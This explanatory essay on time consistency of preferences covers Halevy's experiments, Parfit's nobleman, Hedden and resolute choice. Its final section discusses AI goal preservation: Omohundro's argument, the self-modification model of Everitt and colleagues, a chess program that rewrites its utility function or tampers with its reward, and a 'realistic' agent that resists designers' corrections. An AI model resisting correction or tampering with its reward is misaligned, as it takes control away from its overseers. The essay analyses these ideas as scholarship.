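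The coin toss created a risk that a student could guard against by giving the same answers twice, which would make her look more consistent than she was. In 2013 Halevy ran another version, the robustness treatment, with new students and a gap of five weeks. These students knew only that the experiment had a second part, and only their new answers determined the payments for the last two weeks.

### What the students chose

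The main experiment started with 149 students. Halevy excluded those who missed the second part, those who switched back and forth on a list, and three who always chose the later payment, which left 117. In the robustness treatment, 59 remained. The table classifies these students by their $100 lists and gives an invented example of each pattern.

| Properties satisfied | Example of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Main, strict | Main, weak | Robustness, strict | Robustness, weak |
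|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 104, 104, 104 | 41 | 56 | 22 | 27 |
| Stationarity only | 104, 104, 107 | 25 | 24 | 12 | 10 |
| Time consistency only | 107, 104, 104 | 15 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Time invariance only | 107, 104, 107 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| None | 107, 104, 109 | 24 | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| Total | | 117 | 117 | 59 | 59 |

On the strict reading, every choice expresses a strict preference, so switching points must match exactly. The weak reading allows a difference of $1. Someone who finds $104 in a week just as good as $100 now might take the $104 on one list and the $100 on another. Her switching points would then be $104 and $105, even though her preferences had not changed.

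In the main experiment, 56 of the 117 students (48 per cent) were time consistent on the strict reading and 70 (60 per cent) on the weak one. Halevy's summary that at least half were time consistent therefore fits the weak reading better. In the robustness treatment, the shares were 42 and 56 per cent. The small drop suggests that protection against the coin toss was not the main reason students in the main experiment gave matching answers. Results were similar on the $10 lists, where 53 per cent were time consistent on the strict reading.

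Someone with a fixed present bias, such as a beta-delta discounter, asks for more to postpone an immediate payment than a distant one, and asks for that same higher amount once the distant payment becomes immediate. Only 3 of the 117 students did this, and 5 of the 59 in the robustness treatment. Many more changed their minds in other ways. On the strict reading, 61 students in the main experiment were time inconsistent. Of these, 37 became less patient as the payments approached and 24 became more patient, but the difference was not statistically significant.

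An experimenter who had stopped after week 0 would have misjudged 40 of the 117 students, about a third. The usual inference is that students with non-stationary choices will change their minds and the others will not. But 15 of the 51 students with non-stationary choices kept to them, and 25 of the other 66 students changed theirs.

The averages also suggest that time invariance is the weakest of the three assumptions. In week 0 of the main experiment, the average student wanted $3.68 to delay an immediate payment by a week, and $4.21 to delay a payment due in four weeks by a further week. In week 4, the average student wanted $4.92 to delay an immediate payment by a week. Only the difference between $3.68 and $4.92 was significant at the 5 per cent level. The robustness treatment gave the same result.

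The share of these students who showed present bias was within the range found in other one-day experiments. In week 0, 22 of the 117 (19 per cent) were less patient about immediate money than about distant money. In the other studies that Halevy compares, 17 to 54 per cent of people or choices showed this pattern.

### Doubt about later payments

Halevy offers two explanations for choices that vary with the date. One is that an immediate payment is certain, while a promised one may never arrive. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 how such doubts can produce hyperbolic discounting. Suppose that promised payments fall through at a constant weekly rate h, called the hazard rate. A payment due in d weeks then arrives with probability e^(−hd), so a student who knew h would discount exponentially. If she does not know h, and gives the possible rates an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability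 becomes

S(d) = ∫ e^(−hd) · (1/k) · e^(−h/k) dh = 1/(1 + kd)

where the integral runs over all positive values of h. This is the hyperbolic discount function, with k in place of ρ. Each further week of delay costs less because a promise that lasts for many weeks probably comes from someone reliable.

Suppose k = 0.125 and the student wants only to maximize the expected number of dollars. In week 0 she takes $100 immediately over $110 in week 1, because the $110 is worth $97.80 to her. She prefers $110 in week 5 to $100 in week 4, by $67.70 to $66.70. So far she behaves like the hyperbolic discounter in the previous section, who changed his mind before the payments came. But if the offer still stands in week 4, she has learned that the experimenter is probably reliable. The probability that a payment in week 5 will arrive is now

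S(5)/S(4) = 1.5/1.625 = 0.923

The $110 is worth $101.50 to her, and she waits for it as planned. She is time consistent but neither stationary nor time invariant. One utility function represents her preferences throughout, and only her beliefs have changed.

Eight of the 15 students who satisfied only time consistency had become more patient in this way. The other seven wanted more money to wait from week 4 to week 5 than from week 0 to week 1, and Halevy suggests that they may have expected to miss more tutorials towards the end of term. Doubt can explain either pattern, so this explanation is hard to refute without measuring how much the students trusted him. He tried to reduce doubt among some students by letting them see classmates receive money before they chose, but their average switching points did not differ significantly from those of the other students.

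### Shortage of cash

The other explanation is that some students needed money. A student with no cash and little access to credit may refuse to wait a week even for a good return, and she may not have foreseen in week 0 that she would be short of money in week 4. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list. Twenty-one of them violated time invariance, a third of all the students who violated it.

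Halevy inferred the shortage from the students' choices because he had no data on their finances. Without these 25 students, 51 of the remaining 92 (55 per cent) are time consistent on the strict reading. But 15 of the 53 remaining students with stationary choices still changed their minds, so neither doubt about payments nor an obvious shortage of cash explains every change.

### Wine today and wine in ten days

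A student who needs cash in week 4 may rank complete histories just as she always has. What she would do with $100 depends on what else is happening in her life that week, which Halevy's lists leave out. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to this kind of omission in his blog post *Time consistency and stationarity*. He imagines someone who enjoys a glass of wine now and then but not every day. She had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and knows she will have some in nine days. She prefers to have wine today, but she prefers not to have it ten days from now, because she will have had some the day before.

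Her preferences are not stationary, since moving the same choice ten days into the future reverses her answer. But they are time consistent, because when the tenth day comes she still wants no wine, as she had planned. They therefore can't be time invariant. She answers the question "wine today or not?" one way now and the other way in ten days.

Yet her basic tastes have not changed. On both days she would like wine if she drank none on the surrounding days, and would decline it if she had drunk some the day before. Schwarz argues that time invariance looks harmless only because we forget what comes before and after each choice. The definition compares a glass at one date with a glass at another, as if its value did not depend on the surrounding days. This independence is a form of the separability that Koopmans postulated. Halevy states in a footnote that he imposes no separability on preferences,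 but Schwarz disagrees.

Halevy's proof still holds despite the objection, because it applies to any rankings of dated payments, whatever the reasons for them. The wine drinker satisfies one property and violates two, which is consistent with the proof. But the objection limits what we can infer from a failure of time invariance. If a student's switching point moves from $104 in week 0 to $107 in week 4, she may have come to rank histories differently, or her ranking may be the same and the week less convenient.

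Schwarz would define the ranking over whole histories, including the past, because Koopmans's streams of consumption begin in the present and so leave out yesterday's wine. With complete histories, time invariance would require the same answer only if everything around the choice moved with it. The wine drinker satisfies this condition, since she treats a glass between two dry days the same way whenever it comes. She still violates stationarity, because moving one glass while the other stays put changes her answer. Time consistency and this version of time invariance therefore no longer imply stationarity.

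### Farming households in Nigeria

Testing the role of cash requires information about people's circumstances as well as their choices. In *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, Janssens, Kramer and Swart report a field experiment with 240 adults from Nigerian farming households, whose finances they tracked weekly. In April 2012 each person divided ten vouchers between the next day and a month later, and also between dates two and three months away. A later voucher was worth 200 naira and a sooner one between 100 and 200. Two months later the interviewers returned unexpectedly, showed participants their earlier division for the coming dates, and let them change it. The largest possible payment was worth about three days' work.

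The results closely resemble Halevy's, although both the people and the method were very different.

| Properties satisfied | Canadian students, % | Nigerian adults, % |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35 | 37 |
| Stationarity only | 21 | 20 |
| Time consistency only | 13 | 19 |
| Time invariance only, or none | 31 | 24 |

Only 10 per cent of the Nigerian participants showed present bias in both tests. These participants were less patient about near dates than distant ones in April, and then moved vouchers to the sooner date in June. But the experiment could not detect a bias that applies only to today, because the soonest payment came a day after the decision.

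Part of the apparent stability comes from people who put all ten vouchers on the same date more than once. Such answers hide moderate changes, since someone who has already put every voucher on the early date can't move more forward if they become more eager for early money. Among the 100 people who never repeated an all-or-nothing answer, only 12 per cent satisfied all three properties. But some changes were as small as a single voucher, and ignoring these raises the share of the whole group without violations from 37 to 49 per cent.

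Janssens and colleagues predicted different effects from expected and unexpected shortages. Suppose a farmer who cannot borrow knows in April that she will be short of money in June. In April, she asks for more vouchers on the earlier of two dates if that date is the start of June than if it is tomorrow, and she makes the same choice again in June. Her choices are time consistent but not stationary. If the shortage surprises her, she treats both pairs of dates alike in April, then moves vouchers to the earlier date in June, so her choices are stationary but time inconsistent.

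The evidence supports the prediction about surprises. Thirty participants had little access to credit and lost more than 80 per cent of their household's wealth between the two interviews. Of these, 47 per cent moved vouchers to the sooner date in June after stationary or future-biased choices in April, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else. The difference for expected shortages was in the predicted direction but not significant. Thirty people is a small group, and a large loss of wealth may come with other troubles that affect choices.

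Random errors of the kind Janssens and colleagues modeled do not explain why the two kinds of present-biased violation coincided so rarely. They simulated participants with fixed preferences who sometimes answered carelessly, making random errors. The correlation between the two violations was at least 0.37 in the simulations, compared with 0.13 in the real data.

### Stability over years and choices about work

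Meier and Sprenger found more stability in a longer study, *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, for which they collected choices with real payments from about 1,400 people over two years. The group's choices and estimated discount rates did not change, and individuals' answers were highly correlated over time by the standards of such studies. Some people's preferences still seemed unstable, and tax records did not help to explain whose. According to Janssens and colleagues, random noise could account for all the instability.

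This does not directly contradict the Nigerian results. A group average can stay constant while some members become more patient and others less, and a sudden loss of wealth differs from the ordinary passage of two years. Meier and Sprenger also did not test time consistency, which requires asking about the same payment dates twice. In his dissertation, *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, Wiegand measured individuals' discounting repeatedly and found systematic changes over fairly short periods.

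A different worry about all these experiments is that theories of discounting concern when people enjoy or suffer things, while people can save a payment and spend it later. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger therefore compared choices about money with choices about work. Halevy reports that their subjects were time consistent on average about money but not about work. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) report in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* that people who divided a task between two dates in advance assigned roughly half to the earlier date, but did only about 45 per cent of the work when that date came.

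Halevy doubts that the type of reward caused the difference. Subjects were in a laboratory when they made their advance decisions about work but online when they made the later ones, and the two sets of decisions had different chances of counting. A follow-up with separate groups equalized those chances. Plans and later choices about work then differed significantly only when postponing work carried a heavy penalty.

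### When new information explains a change of mind

Even a perfectly controlled experiment may not reveal time inconsistency, because people learn things between the two decisions. Strack and Taubinsky ask which changes of mind a time-consistent expected-utility maximizer could never make. In their model, an option x has utility u(x, s), where s is everything relevant that the person learns before the second decision, such as how hungry or busy she is. Before learning s, she ranks the options by the expected value of u(x, s).

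A person like this can reverse a plan without her utility function changing. Halevy would classify her as time inconsistent, because his definition compares how she ranks dated payments at two times, regardless of what happened between the two rankings.

Suppose she plans to choose A over B, but when the time comes she takes B in 99 cases out of 100. This is compatible with expected utility if B is better by 1 in those cases and A is better by 100 in the remaining one. In advance, A's expected utility is higher by 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01. An observer who sees only which option she takes can't tell how much better it is, so he can't rule this out unless she always takes B. In that case A would be worse every time, so it couldn't be better on average.

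Strack and Taubinsky prove that the same holds for larger sets of options, under two main conditions. The options must lie along a line, such as different amounts of work, and her later preferences must have a single peak, so that options get worse the further they are from her favorite in either direction. If an observer also knows her complete ranking in advance, he can reject time-consistent expected utility only if she is certain to reverse her preference between some pair of options. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this type with such a reversal. In practice, researchers see each person change her mind at most a few times, and usually have to treat people who made the same plan as identical.

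A well-known experiment on snacks shows how much this matters. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let people choose between a healthy and an unhealthy snack a week in advance, and then unexpectedly let them choose again on the day. The share who chose the healthy snack fell from about 50 to about 20 per cent. This looks like present bias, but Strack and Taubinsky construct a time-consistent population that makes nearly the same choices:

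1. On the day, each person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling too full for anything but healthy food. The healthy snack is then better by 5 units of utility. Otherwise the unhealthy one is better by 1.
2. In advance, 38 per cent of people do not know how they will feel. They choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1.
3. The other 62 per cent already know how they will feel, and a fifth of them choose the healthy snack. The total in advance is therefore 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.62, or about 50 per cent.
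4. On the day everyone knows, and only 20 per cent choose the healthy snack.

About 30 per cent of the population switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, even though everyone maximizes expected utility with an unchanged utility function. The example is contrived, but the choices alone do not rule it out.

The results on work have a similar weakness. Suppose a worker does a share x of a task on the first day and the rest on the second, at a total cost of

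θ₁ · x² + θ₂ · (1 − x)²

where θ₁ and θ₂ measure how unpleasant work is on each day. If he expects both to be 1, he plans x = 1/2. If he learns nothing new, but on the first day multiplies the second day's cost by β, he chooses x so that x/(1 − x) = β. Doing 45 per cent of the work would then imply β = 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, which is a moderate present bias.

Suppose instead that he has no present bias, but learns on the first day whether θ₂ is 0.4 or 1.6, which are equally likely. He does 29 per cent of the work that day if the second day will be easy and 62 per cent if it will be hard, an average of 45 per cent. By varying what workers learn and when, Strack and Taubinsky obtain estimates of β from 0.56 to 1.53 using similar data and the same cost function. The highest estimate would mean a strong bias towards the future.

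In most studies people revise their plans towards whatever is more immediately pleasant. Strack and Taubinsky think this is unlikely to be a coincidence, so they do not dismiss present bias. But they calculate that stable differences in people's time preferences explain at most 2 per cent of the variation in how subjects revised their plans for work. Most of the variation between people must therefore come from something that changes from one occasion to the next.

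Strack and Taubinsky (2026), the published version of the article, keeps the main result and shows how researchers can avoid the problem by measuring how strongly people prefer an option as well as which one they prefer. Suppose that a week in advance, someone would give up $1 of later income to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay $5 to get the healthy snack instead in a fifth of cases, and $1 to get the unhealthy one instead in the rest. On average, the healthy snack is then worth only $0.20 more to her than the unhealthy one (0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1). If she were time consistent and correctly foresaw how she might feel, this average would equal the $1 she offered in advance.

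This comparison works only if a dollar is worth the same to her whatever she learns in between. That is plausible if the sum is small and paid long after the snack, but much less plausible for a farmer who may lose most of her savings before the second interview.

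## The young nobleman: foreseeing a change in one's own utility function

People can also change their minds without learning anything new, because they come to want something else, and sometimes they foresee the change. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. In middle age, he has lost his ideals and asks her to let him revoke it.

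Expected-utility theory applies to the young man and to the older one, but it is less clear whether it applies to the change from one to the other. Some people argue that a rational agent would keep its utility function fixed, either because others can exploit anyone whose utilities change, or because a change looks bad when judged by the agent's current utilities.

### One man, two utility functions

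Suppose the nobleman is 25 and will inherit at 40. Three things could then happen to the land, and he assigns them these utilities:

| | Peasants get everything | Peasants get half | He keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility at 25 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Utility at 40 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms at its age. Expected utility gives every lottery a single number, so he can always compare two lotteries and his preferences never run in a circle. Mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third outcome narrows the gap between their expected utilities without reversing it, so independence holds. Continuity also holds. At both 25 and 40, he finds giving away half exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.6 chance that the peasants get everything and a 0.4 chance that he keeps everything.

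He agrees with his younger self on almost nothing else. His utilities at 40 are 1 minus his utilities at 25, so every preference he had between two lotteries at 25 is reversed at 40.

The woman with the green and red shirts wanted different things on different days, but she always ranked whole histories the same way. The nobleman ranks the same three histories differently at 25 and at 40, and they differ only in what happens to the land when he is 40. A man with a fixed ranking might want the land to go wherever he turns out to favor at 40, but he would have no reason to sign the document. By signing, the nobleman shows that at 25 he wants the peasants to have the land even if he later objects.

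### Paying twice for the same land

To see how he could lose money, suppose that one unit of utility is worth 10,000 rubles to him at both ages, and that he keeps the land unless he signs it away. A lawyer makes him two offers:

1. At 25 he can pay 1,000 rubles for a document that will give the peasants all the land when he is 40. This would raise his utility from 0 to 0.9, so he pays.
2. At 39, by now a conservative with the second set of utilities, he can pay another 1,000 rubles to cancel the document. If he refuses, he will lose the land and have a utility of −0.1. If he pays, he will have 0.8, so he pays again.

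He keeps the land, as he would have done anyway, and has 2,000 rubles less. By his utilities at 25, this result is worth −0.2, compared with 0 for refusing both offers. By his later utilities, it is worth 0.8, compared with 1 for refusing both. At both ages, he prefers refusing both offers to accepting both.

Foresight prevents this loss. If he knows at 25 that he will cancel the document, buying it is worth −0.2 to him and not buying it is worth 0, so he does not buy it. He looks instead for a document he will be unable to cancel, and would pay up to 10,000 rubles for one. Parfit's nobleman does this by requiring his wife's consent for any cancellation. He then loses the land when he is older, as he wanted when he was young.

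In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz says that an exploitation argument must show that someone who violates a supposed rule of rationality is open to a guaranteed loss against a bookie who knows no more than she does. The lawyer's offers do not meet this standard. If the nobleman expects his ideals to fade, he turns down the first offer. If he does not, a lawyer who counts on the change profits from knowing more than he does, and anyone can lose money to a better-informed dealer.

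### Two gifts that cancel out

*Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, by the philosopher Brian Hedden (2013), presents a variant that removes this defence. A 20-year-old left-winger knows that he will be an equally fervent right-winger by middle age and will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can now sign a binding contract to give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. At 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes, whether or not he signed. Since the two gifts would cancel out, at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

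Suppose he assigns a value of 2 to a gift to the side he favors at the time, −2 to a gift to the other side, and −1 to giving up the money for each gift.

| | Utility at 20 | Utility at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing gift only | 1 | −3 |
| Neither gift | 0 | 0 |
| Both gifts | −2 | −2 |
| Right-wing gift only | −3 | 1 |

At 60 he will make the right-wing gift whether or not he signed at 20, because it raises his utility from 0 to 1 if he did not sign and from −3 to −2 if he did. He can foresee this at 20, so he is choosing between both gifts, worth −2 to him then, and the right-wing gift alone, worth −3. He therefore signs, knowing that he will spend his whole inheritance on two gifts that achieve nothing.

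As Hedden points out, this is a prisoner's dilemma, with the man's younger and older selves as the two prisoners. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did.

### One person's loss or two people's

Real prisoners in this position both lose, though neither is irrational. The lawyer could also have earned his 2,000 rubles from two people. Suppose two cousins, a socialist and a conservative, can each instruct the lawyer about a family estate. The socialist pays 1,000 rubles to have the land signed over to the peasants, and the conservative pays 1,000 to have the order cancelled. The estate's ownership doesn't change, and both cousins would prefer that neither had paid. The lawyer profits from their disagreement, but nobody would conclude that one of them must have incoherent preferences.

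The philosopher David Christensen showed in 1991 that the same parallel holds for bets. A bookie who can profit from one person's change of belief could make the same profit from two people who disagree. A change of belief can also cost someone money without being irrational. A woman is 95 per cent sure today that she had toast for breakfast, but she expects to be only 50 per cent sure in a year because her memory will have faded. A bookie can sell her a bet for 95 cents that pays $1 if she had toast, then buy it back a year later for 50 cents. She loses 45 cents whatever she ate.

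Parfit's discussion weakens the natural objection that the cousins are two people and the nobleman is one. He contrasts two views of personal identity. On the Simple View, being the same person is a deep fact that holds completely or not at all. On the Complex View, it consists in physical and psychological continuity. Memories, intentions and character traits connect different parts of a life more or less strongly, much as institutions and a population connect different periods of a nation's history. On this view, it can be natural to describe a man who has lost his central ideals as a later self of the young man who held them.

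The wife may find this description accurate. Most of us think that someone we have made a promise to can always release us from it if his judgment is sound. An addict begging for cigarettes and Odysseus tied to the mast don't meet that condition, but nothing clouds the nobleman's judgment in middle age. Parfit suggests that if his wife still feels bound, it is because she made her promise to the young man, and her husband can no longer speak for him.

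The Complex View makes it more plausible to treat the young man and the older one as separate agents, but none of this proves that they are, and Parfit doesn't claim that it does. Someone who thinks the loss shows irrationality in the nobleman but not in the cousins still needs to explain what unity a person's life must have for that person to be rational, because the loss alone doesn't establish that.

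### Does rationality bind a person across time?

Hedden thinks rationality demands no such unity. *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman's critical review of Hedden's later book, quotes the two claims that make up Hedden's view, time-slice rationality. The first is that all requirements of rationality apply to a person at a single time. The second is that, in working out how to be rational now, a person should treat beliefs about her own attitudes at other times the same way as beliefs about other people's attitudes. On this view, the nobleman at 25 should take account of the conservative he will become, as he would a conservative cousin, but has no duty to agree with his future self.

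In Hedden's reconstruction of the opposing argument, whatever the donor does, he seems to do something he ought not to do. He ought to make the left-wing gift because it is better by his ranking at 20, and he ought to make the right-wing gift because it is better by his ranking at 60, but he ought not to make both. If rational people never do what they ought not to do, a rational person could not have these preferences.

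Hedden's answer is that "ought" applies only to a person's options, and that these are the decisions he can make at the time. Nobody performs a forty-year sequence of gifts in one decision. The donor's rationality therefore depends on what he believed about his own decisions when he made them:

- If he knew that any decision at 20 would settle what he did at 60, he should have decided to make the left-wing gift and never the right-wing one. Signing the contract and leaving the rest open was irrational.
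- If he wrongly believed this, he made the right decision at 20 and, having reopened the question, the right decision at 60. His mistake was a false belief about himself.
- If he believed that nothing he decided at 20 could affect what he did at 60, he was right to sign, and later right to give.

Under the last two descriptions, he loses $100,000 without making an irrational decision. Hedden concludes that a foreseeable loss is a symptom with many possible causes. Cyclic preferences may still be irrational, for example because one cannot have more reason to want A than B, B than C, and C than A, but this would be a fault in a single ranking at a single time, which the donor does not have.

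Philosophers who believe in norms across time can accept much of this and look for a different fault. Michael Bratman and Christine Korsgaard stress how much of human agency depends on forming intentions that guide what we do later. Writing a book or raising a child takes years, and nobody can sensibly begin if she expects to reconsider from scratch every morning. On this view, there may be nothing wrong with the donor's preferences, but he lacks the ability to settle a matter for his later self. Hedden acknowledges that someone could treat this ability as a requirement of rationality.

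Abelard Podgorski defends norms across time in another way, arguing that reasoning takes time and that we can evaluate a process of thought as well as the states it passes through. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that there may be requirements on such processes, but only as consequences of more basic requirements on how a person should be at each moment.

*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines a requirement across time as irreducible if someone can break it without breaking any requirement that applies at one time. A rule that the nobleman must keep his ranking would be irreducible in this sense, since he satisfies the axioms at both 25 and 40. The axioms cannot support such a rule, so its defenders need another justification.

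Being exploitable is a poor reason to call a change in preferences irrational, because it doesn't depend on why the person changed. Suppose one nobleman turns conservative because he has grown fond of his own comfort, and another because he has thought hard about property and decided his earlier principles were mistaken. Both would pay the lawyer 2,000 rubles if they did not foresee the change, and both would make Hedden's two gifts if they did. If these losses made the first man irrational, they would make the second irrational too, but few people think it is irrational to change one's mind after careful thought.

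Drawing on Hedden, DiGiovanni goes further in *Against dynamic consistency*. He doubts that rationality requires consistency over time at all, since in principle a person at different times is no more a single decision-maker than several people are. This is harder to accept in everyday cases. Someone who pays on Monday for a gym visit on Tuesday, then pays again on Tuesday to get out of it, seems to be managing her affairs badly, even if each payment made sense when she made it. But we can call her unwise, and advise her to find ways to commit herself in advance, without saying that her preferences on either day were irrational.

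### Keeping a resolution

The donor could avoid his loss if he were able to make a plan and stick to it, even when his later ranking favored something else. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute person expects his plan to influence his later choices, whereas the sophisticated planner of the previous sections takes those choices as given and plans around them.

Suppose the donor resolves at 20 to make neither gift. If he keeps to this, the result is worth 0 to him at both ages instead of −2. But at 20, if he trusts his older self not to give, he could raise his utility from 0 to 1 by signing the contract, and at 60 he could get the same increase from a right-wing gift. Since each self has to give up a gain, the plan is more like a bargain between them than a young man's orders to his future self. If the older man breaks it, the younger one can no longer respond.

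One way to defend resolute choice is to evaluate strategies for making decisions instead of individual acts. People who can keep resolutions do better than people who cannot, so keeping them is rational, even when it goes against the person's preferences at the time. Critics ask by what standard the individual act is then rational. If the standard is the person's preferences among the options in front of him, the gift at 60 still meets it and restraint does not, however useful the general habit may be.

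In cases of temptation, the resolute person has a good answer. A man who turns down a third bottle of wine in the evening acts on the ranking he had in the afternoon and will have again the next morning. He can regard the brief change in between as an interruption. The donor, by contrast, never returns to the opinions he held at 20. His resolution has to rest on the only preference about the gifts that he holds at both ages, which is that making neither gift is better than making both.

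The nobleman has even less basis for relying on a resolution. Suppose he resolves at 25 to buy the lawyer's document and never cancel it. At 25 the plan is worth 0.9 to him. At 39 it is worth −0.1, the worst result either offer could lead to, whereas he would have had 1 without the plan. Such a resolution lets his younger self control his older self, with no benefit that the older self would recognize. Parfit observes that someone who promises "I, and all my later selves, shall help you" may plausibly have bound only his present self. A nobleman who thinks so has good reason to trust his wife's promise rather than his own.

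### Why an agent might protect its goals

At 25, the nobleman assigns a utility of 1 to the peasants getting the land and 0 to keeping it himself. He signs the document because he foresees that he will give them the land if he is still a socialist when he inherits, but keep it if he has become a conservative. For the same reason, he would take a medicine at 25 to preserve his ideals if he could.

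In a 2008 paper on artificial intelligence, Steve Omohundro generalized this reasoning. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its own goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it. The question matters for machines because a program with access to its own code might be able to change its goals directly. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016), whether Omohundro's argument works depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

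In their model, an agent chooses at each step t both an ordinary action and the utility function uₜ₊₁ that it will have at the next step. Choosing uₜ again leaves the agent unchanged. The environment responds with an observation, and the step contributes a period utility between 0 and 1, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent discounts exponentially by a factor γ. Its policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible past. When the agent considers changing its utility function, it needs to know which function should score the later steps and which policy will determine the later actions.

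| Agent | Scores later steps by | Expects later actions to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have by then | its present policy |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have by then |

In symbols, with hₖ for everything that has happened up to step k, a hedonistic agent at time t maximizes the expected value of

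uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ · uₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ² · uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …

while ignorant and realistic agents both maximize the expected value of

uₜ(hₜ) + γ · uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ² · uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …

The last two differ only in what they predict. An ignorant agent does not take into account that a new utility function would make it act differently.

### A potion for contentment

Suppose the nobleman has inherited early and is still a socialist. He plans to hand over a third of the estate in each of the next three years, and officials will approve each transfer with probability 0.8. A year with a successful transfer has a utility of 1, any other year has a utility of 0, and he does not discount future utility. Before he begins, someone offers him a potion that would make him perfectly content, so that every year would have a utility of 1 whatever happened. He would then lose interest in the transfers and keep the land.

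| He evaluates the future as | Without the potion | With the potion |
|---|---|---|
| a hedonistic agent | 2.4 | 3 |
| an ignorant agent | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| a realistic agent | 2.4 | 0 |

As a hedonistic agent he drinks, because he will be satisfied every year. As an ignorant agent he is indifferent, because he imagines himself still handing over land after drinking. He refuses only as a realistic agent, because he sees that he would stop giving land away and counts this as a loss by his current utilities.

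Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. Adopting a utility function that assigns 1 to everything is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, since no plan can achieve more than 1 at every step. This remains true even if the agent correctly predicts how the change will affect its behavior. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may change itself by accident and then perform very badly. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise.

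A realistic agent may still alter itself in harmless ways, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification. Everitt and colleagues' result is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent chooses between equally good actions.

They illustrate the difference with a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program would type the command and then have no reason to win at chess. A realistic program would not type it, because it would predict that its successor would win fewer games. The theorem does not rule out the realistic program tampering with the reward signal from the chessboard, since that would leave its utility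 function unchanged.

The theorem gives less support than it may seem to for the claim that rational agents keep their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues themselves call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, because such agents maximize that function by definition. The theorem derives the consequences of judging the future by present utility, but does not show that agents should judge it that way.

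The hedonistic agent may even have more stable preferences than the nobleman. If descriptions of histories include its changes of utility function, it can rank all histories by a single rule: the more satisfied it is at each step, by its standards at that step, the better. This rule stays the same even if the agent replaces its utility function every day. Its apparent changes of goals are then more like the shirt wearer's swap on a Saturday. The axioms allow this ranking as well as the nobleman's, and people who care about their own future contentment may well rank histories this way. The next section discusses how much weight future utilities should get.

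Resistance to change can also be a drawback. If the designers of a realistic agent gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to improve as it learned more about what people want, it may prefer to modify itself to stop learning.

### An agent that drops its goal

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro's argument has to rely on means-rationality alone, since it is meant to apply to agents with any goals. But they argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

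A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints half the wall that day but does not press the button. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, so she leaves the rest unpainted. It seems that there is no day on which she has a goal and fails to pursue it.

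Southan and colleagues claim that an agent that gives up a goal has not been irrational about means. They do not predict that agents will abandon their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

The obvious reply is that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses. Whether a person has neglected a means to her end does not depend on what she wants when the failure comes to light. Someone who hopes to catch a train tomorrow and tears up her ticket tonight is irrational tonight, even if she no longer wants to travel by morning.

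Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself in advance of the means to an end, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. A woman who gives up her train ticket may later stand on the platform still wanting to travel. If she gives up the goal of travelling instead, not travelling cannot frustrate anything she wants at the time.

Whether this exception holds depends on what Marian wants. She may be painting for pleasure, and not mind leaving the wall unfinished if she loses interest in it. Many goals are like this, and nobody thinks a child irrational for failing to preserve a desire to finish a jigsaw. Or Marian may want the wall to be blue for a friend who is moving in, whatever she feels about it by then.

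A utility function over histories makes the difference explicit. Suppose that on the first day she assigns a blue wall a utility of 1. If she assigns a half-painted wall 0 whether or not she still cares about it, pressing the button has a utility of 1 and not pressing has 0, so by not pressing she fails to maximize expected utility by her own first-day ranking. If she assigns a half-painted wall 0 only in histories where she still wants it blue, and 1 in the others, she loses nothing by not pressing.

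The timing argument therefore counts against the claim that merely having a goal commits an agent to keeping it. It does not apply to someone like the nobleman at 25, who wants the peasants to have the land even if he later stops caring about them. If he could preserve his ideals with little sacrifice and did not, he would be acting against his own ranking.

But goal preservation gives him a reason to sign only before his utility function changes. At 40, under the same rule, he should maximize the expected value of the utility function he has then, and by that function he should ask his wife to revoke the document. Goal preservation therefore cannot show that he makes a mistake by asking her.

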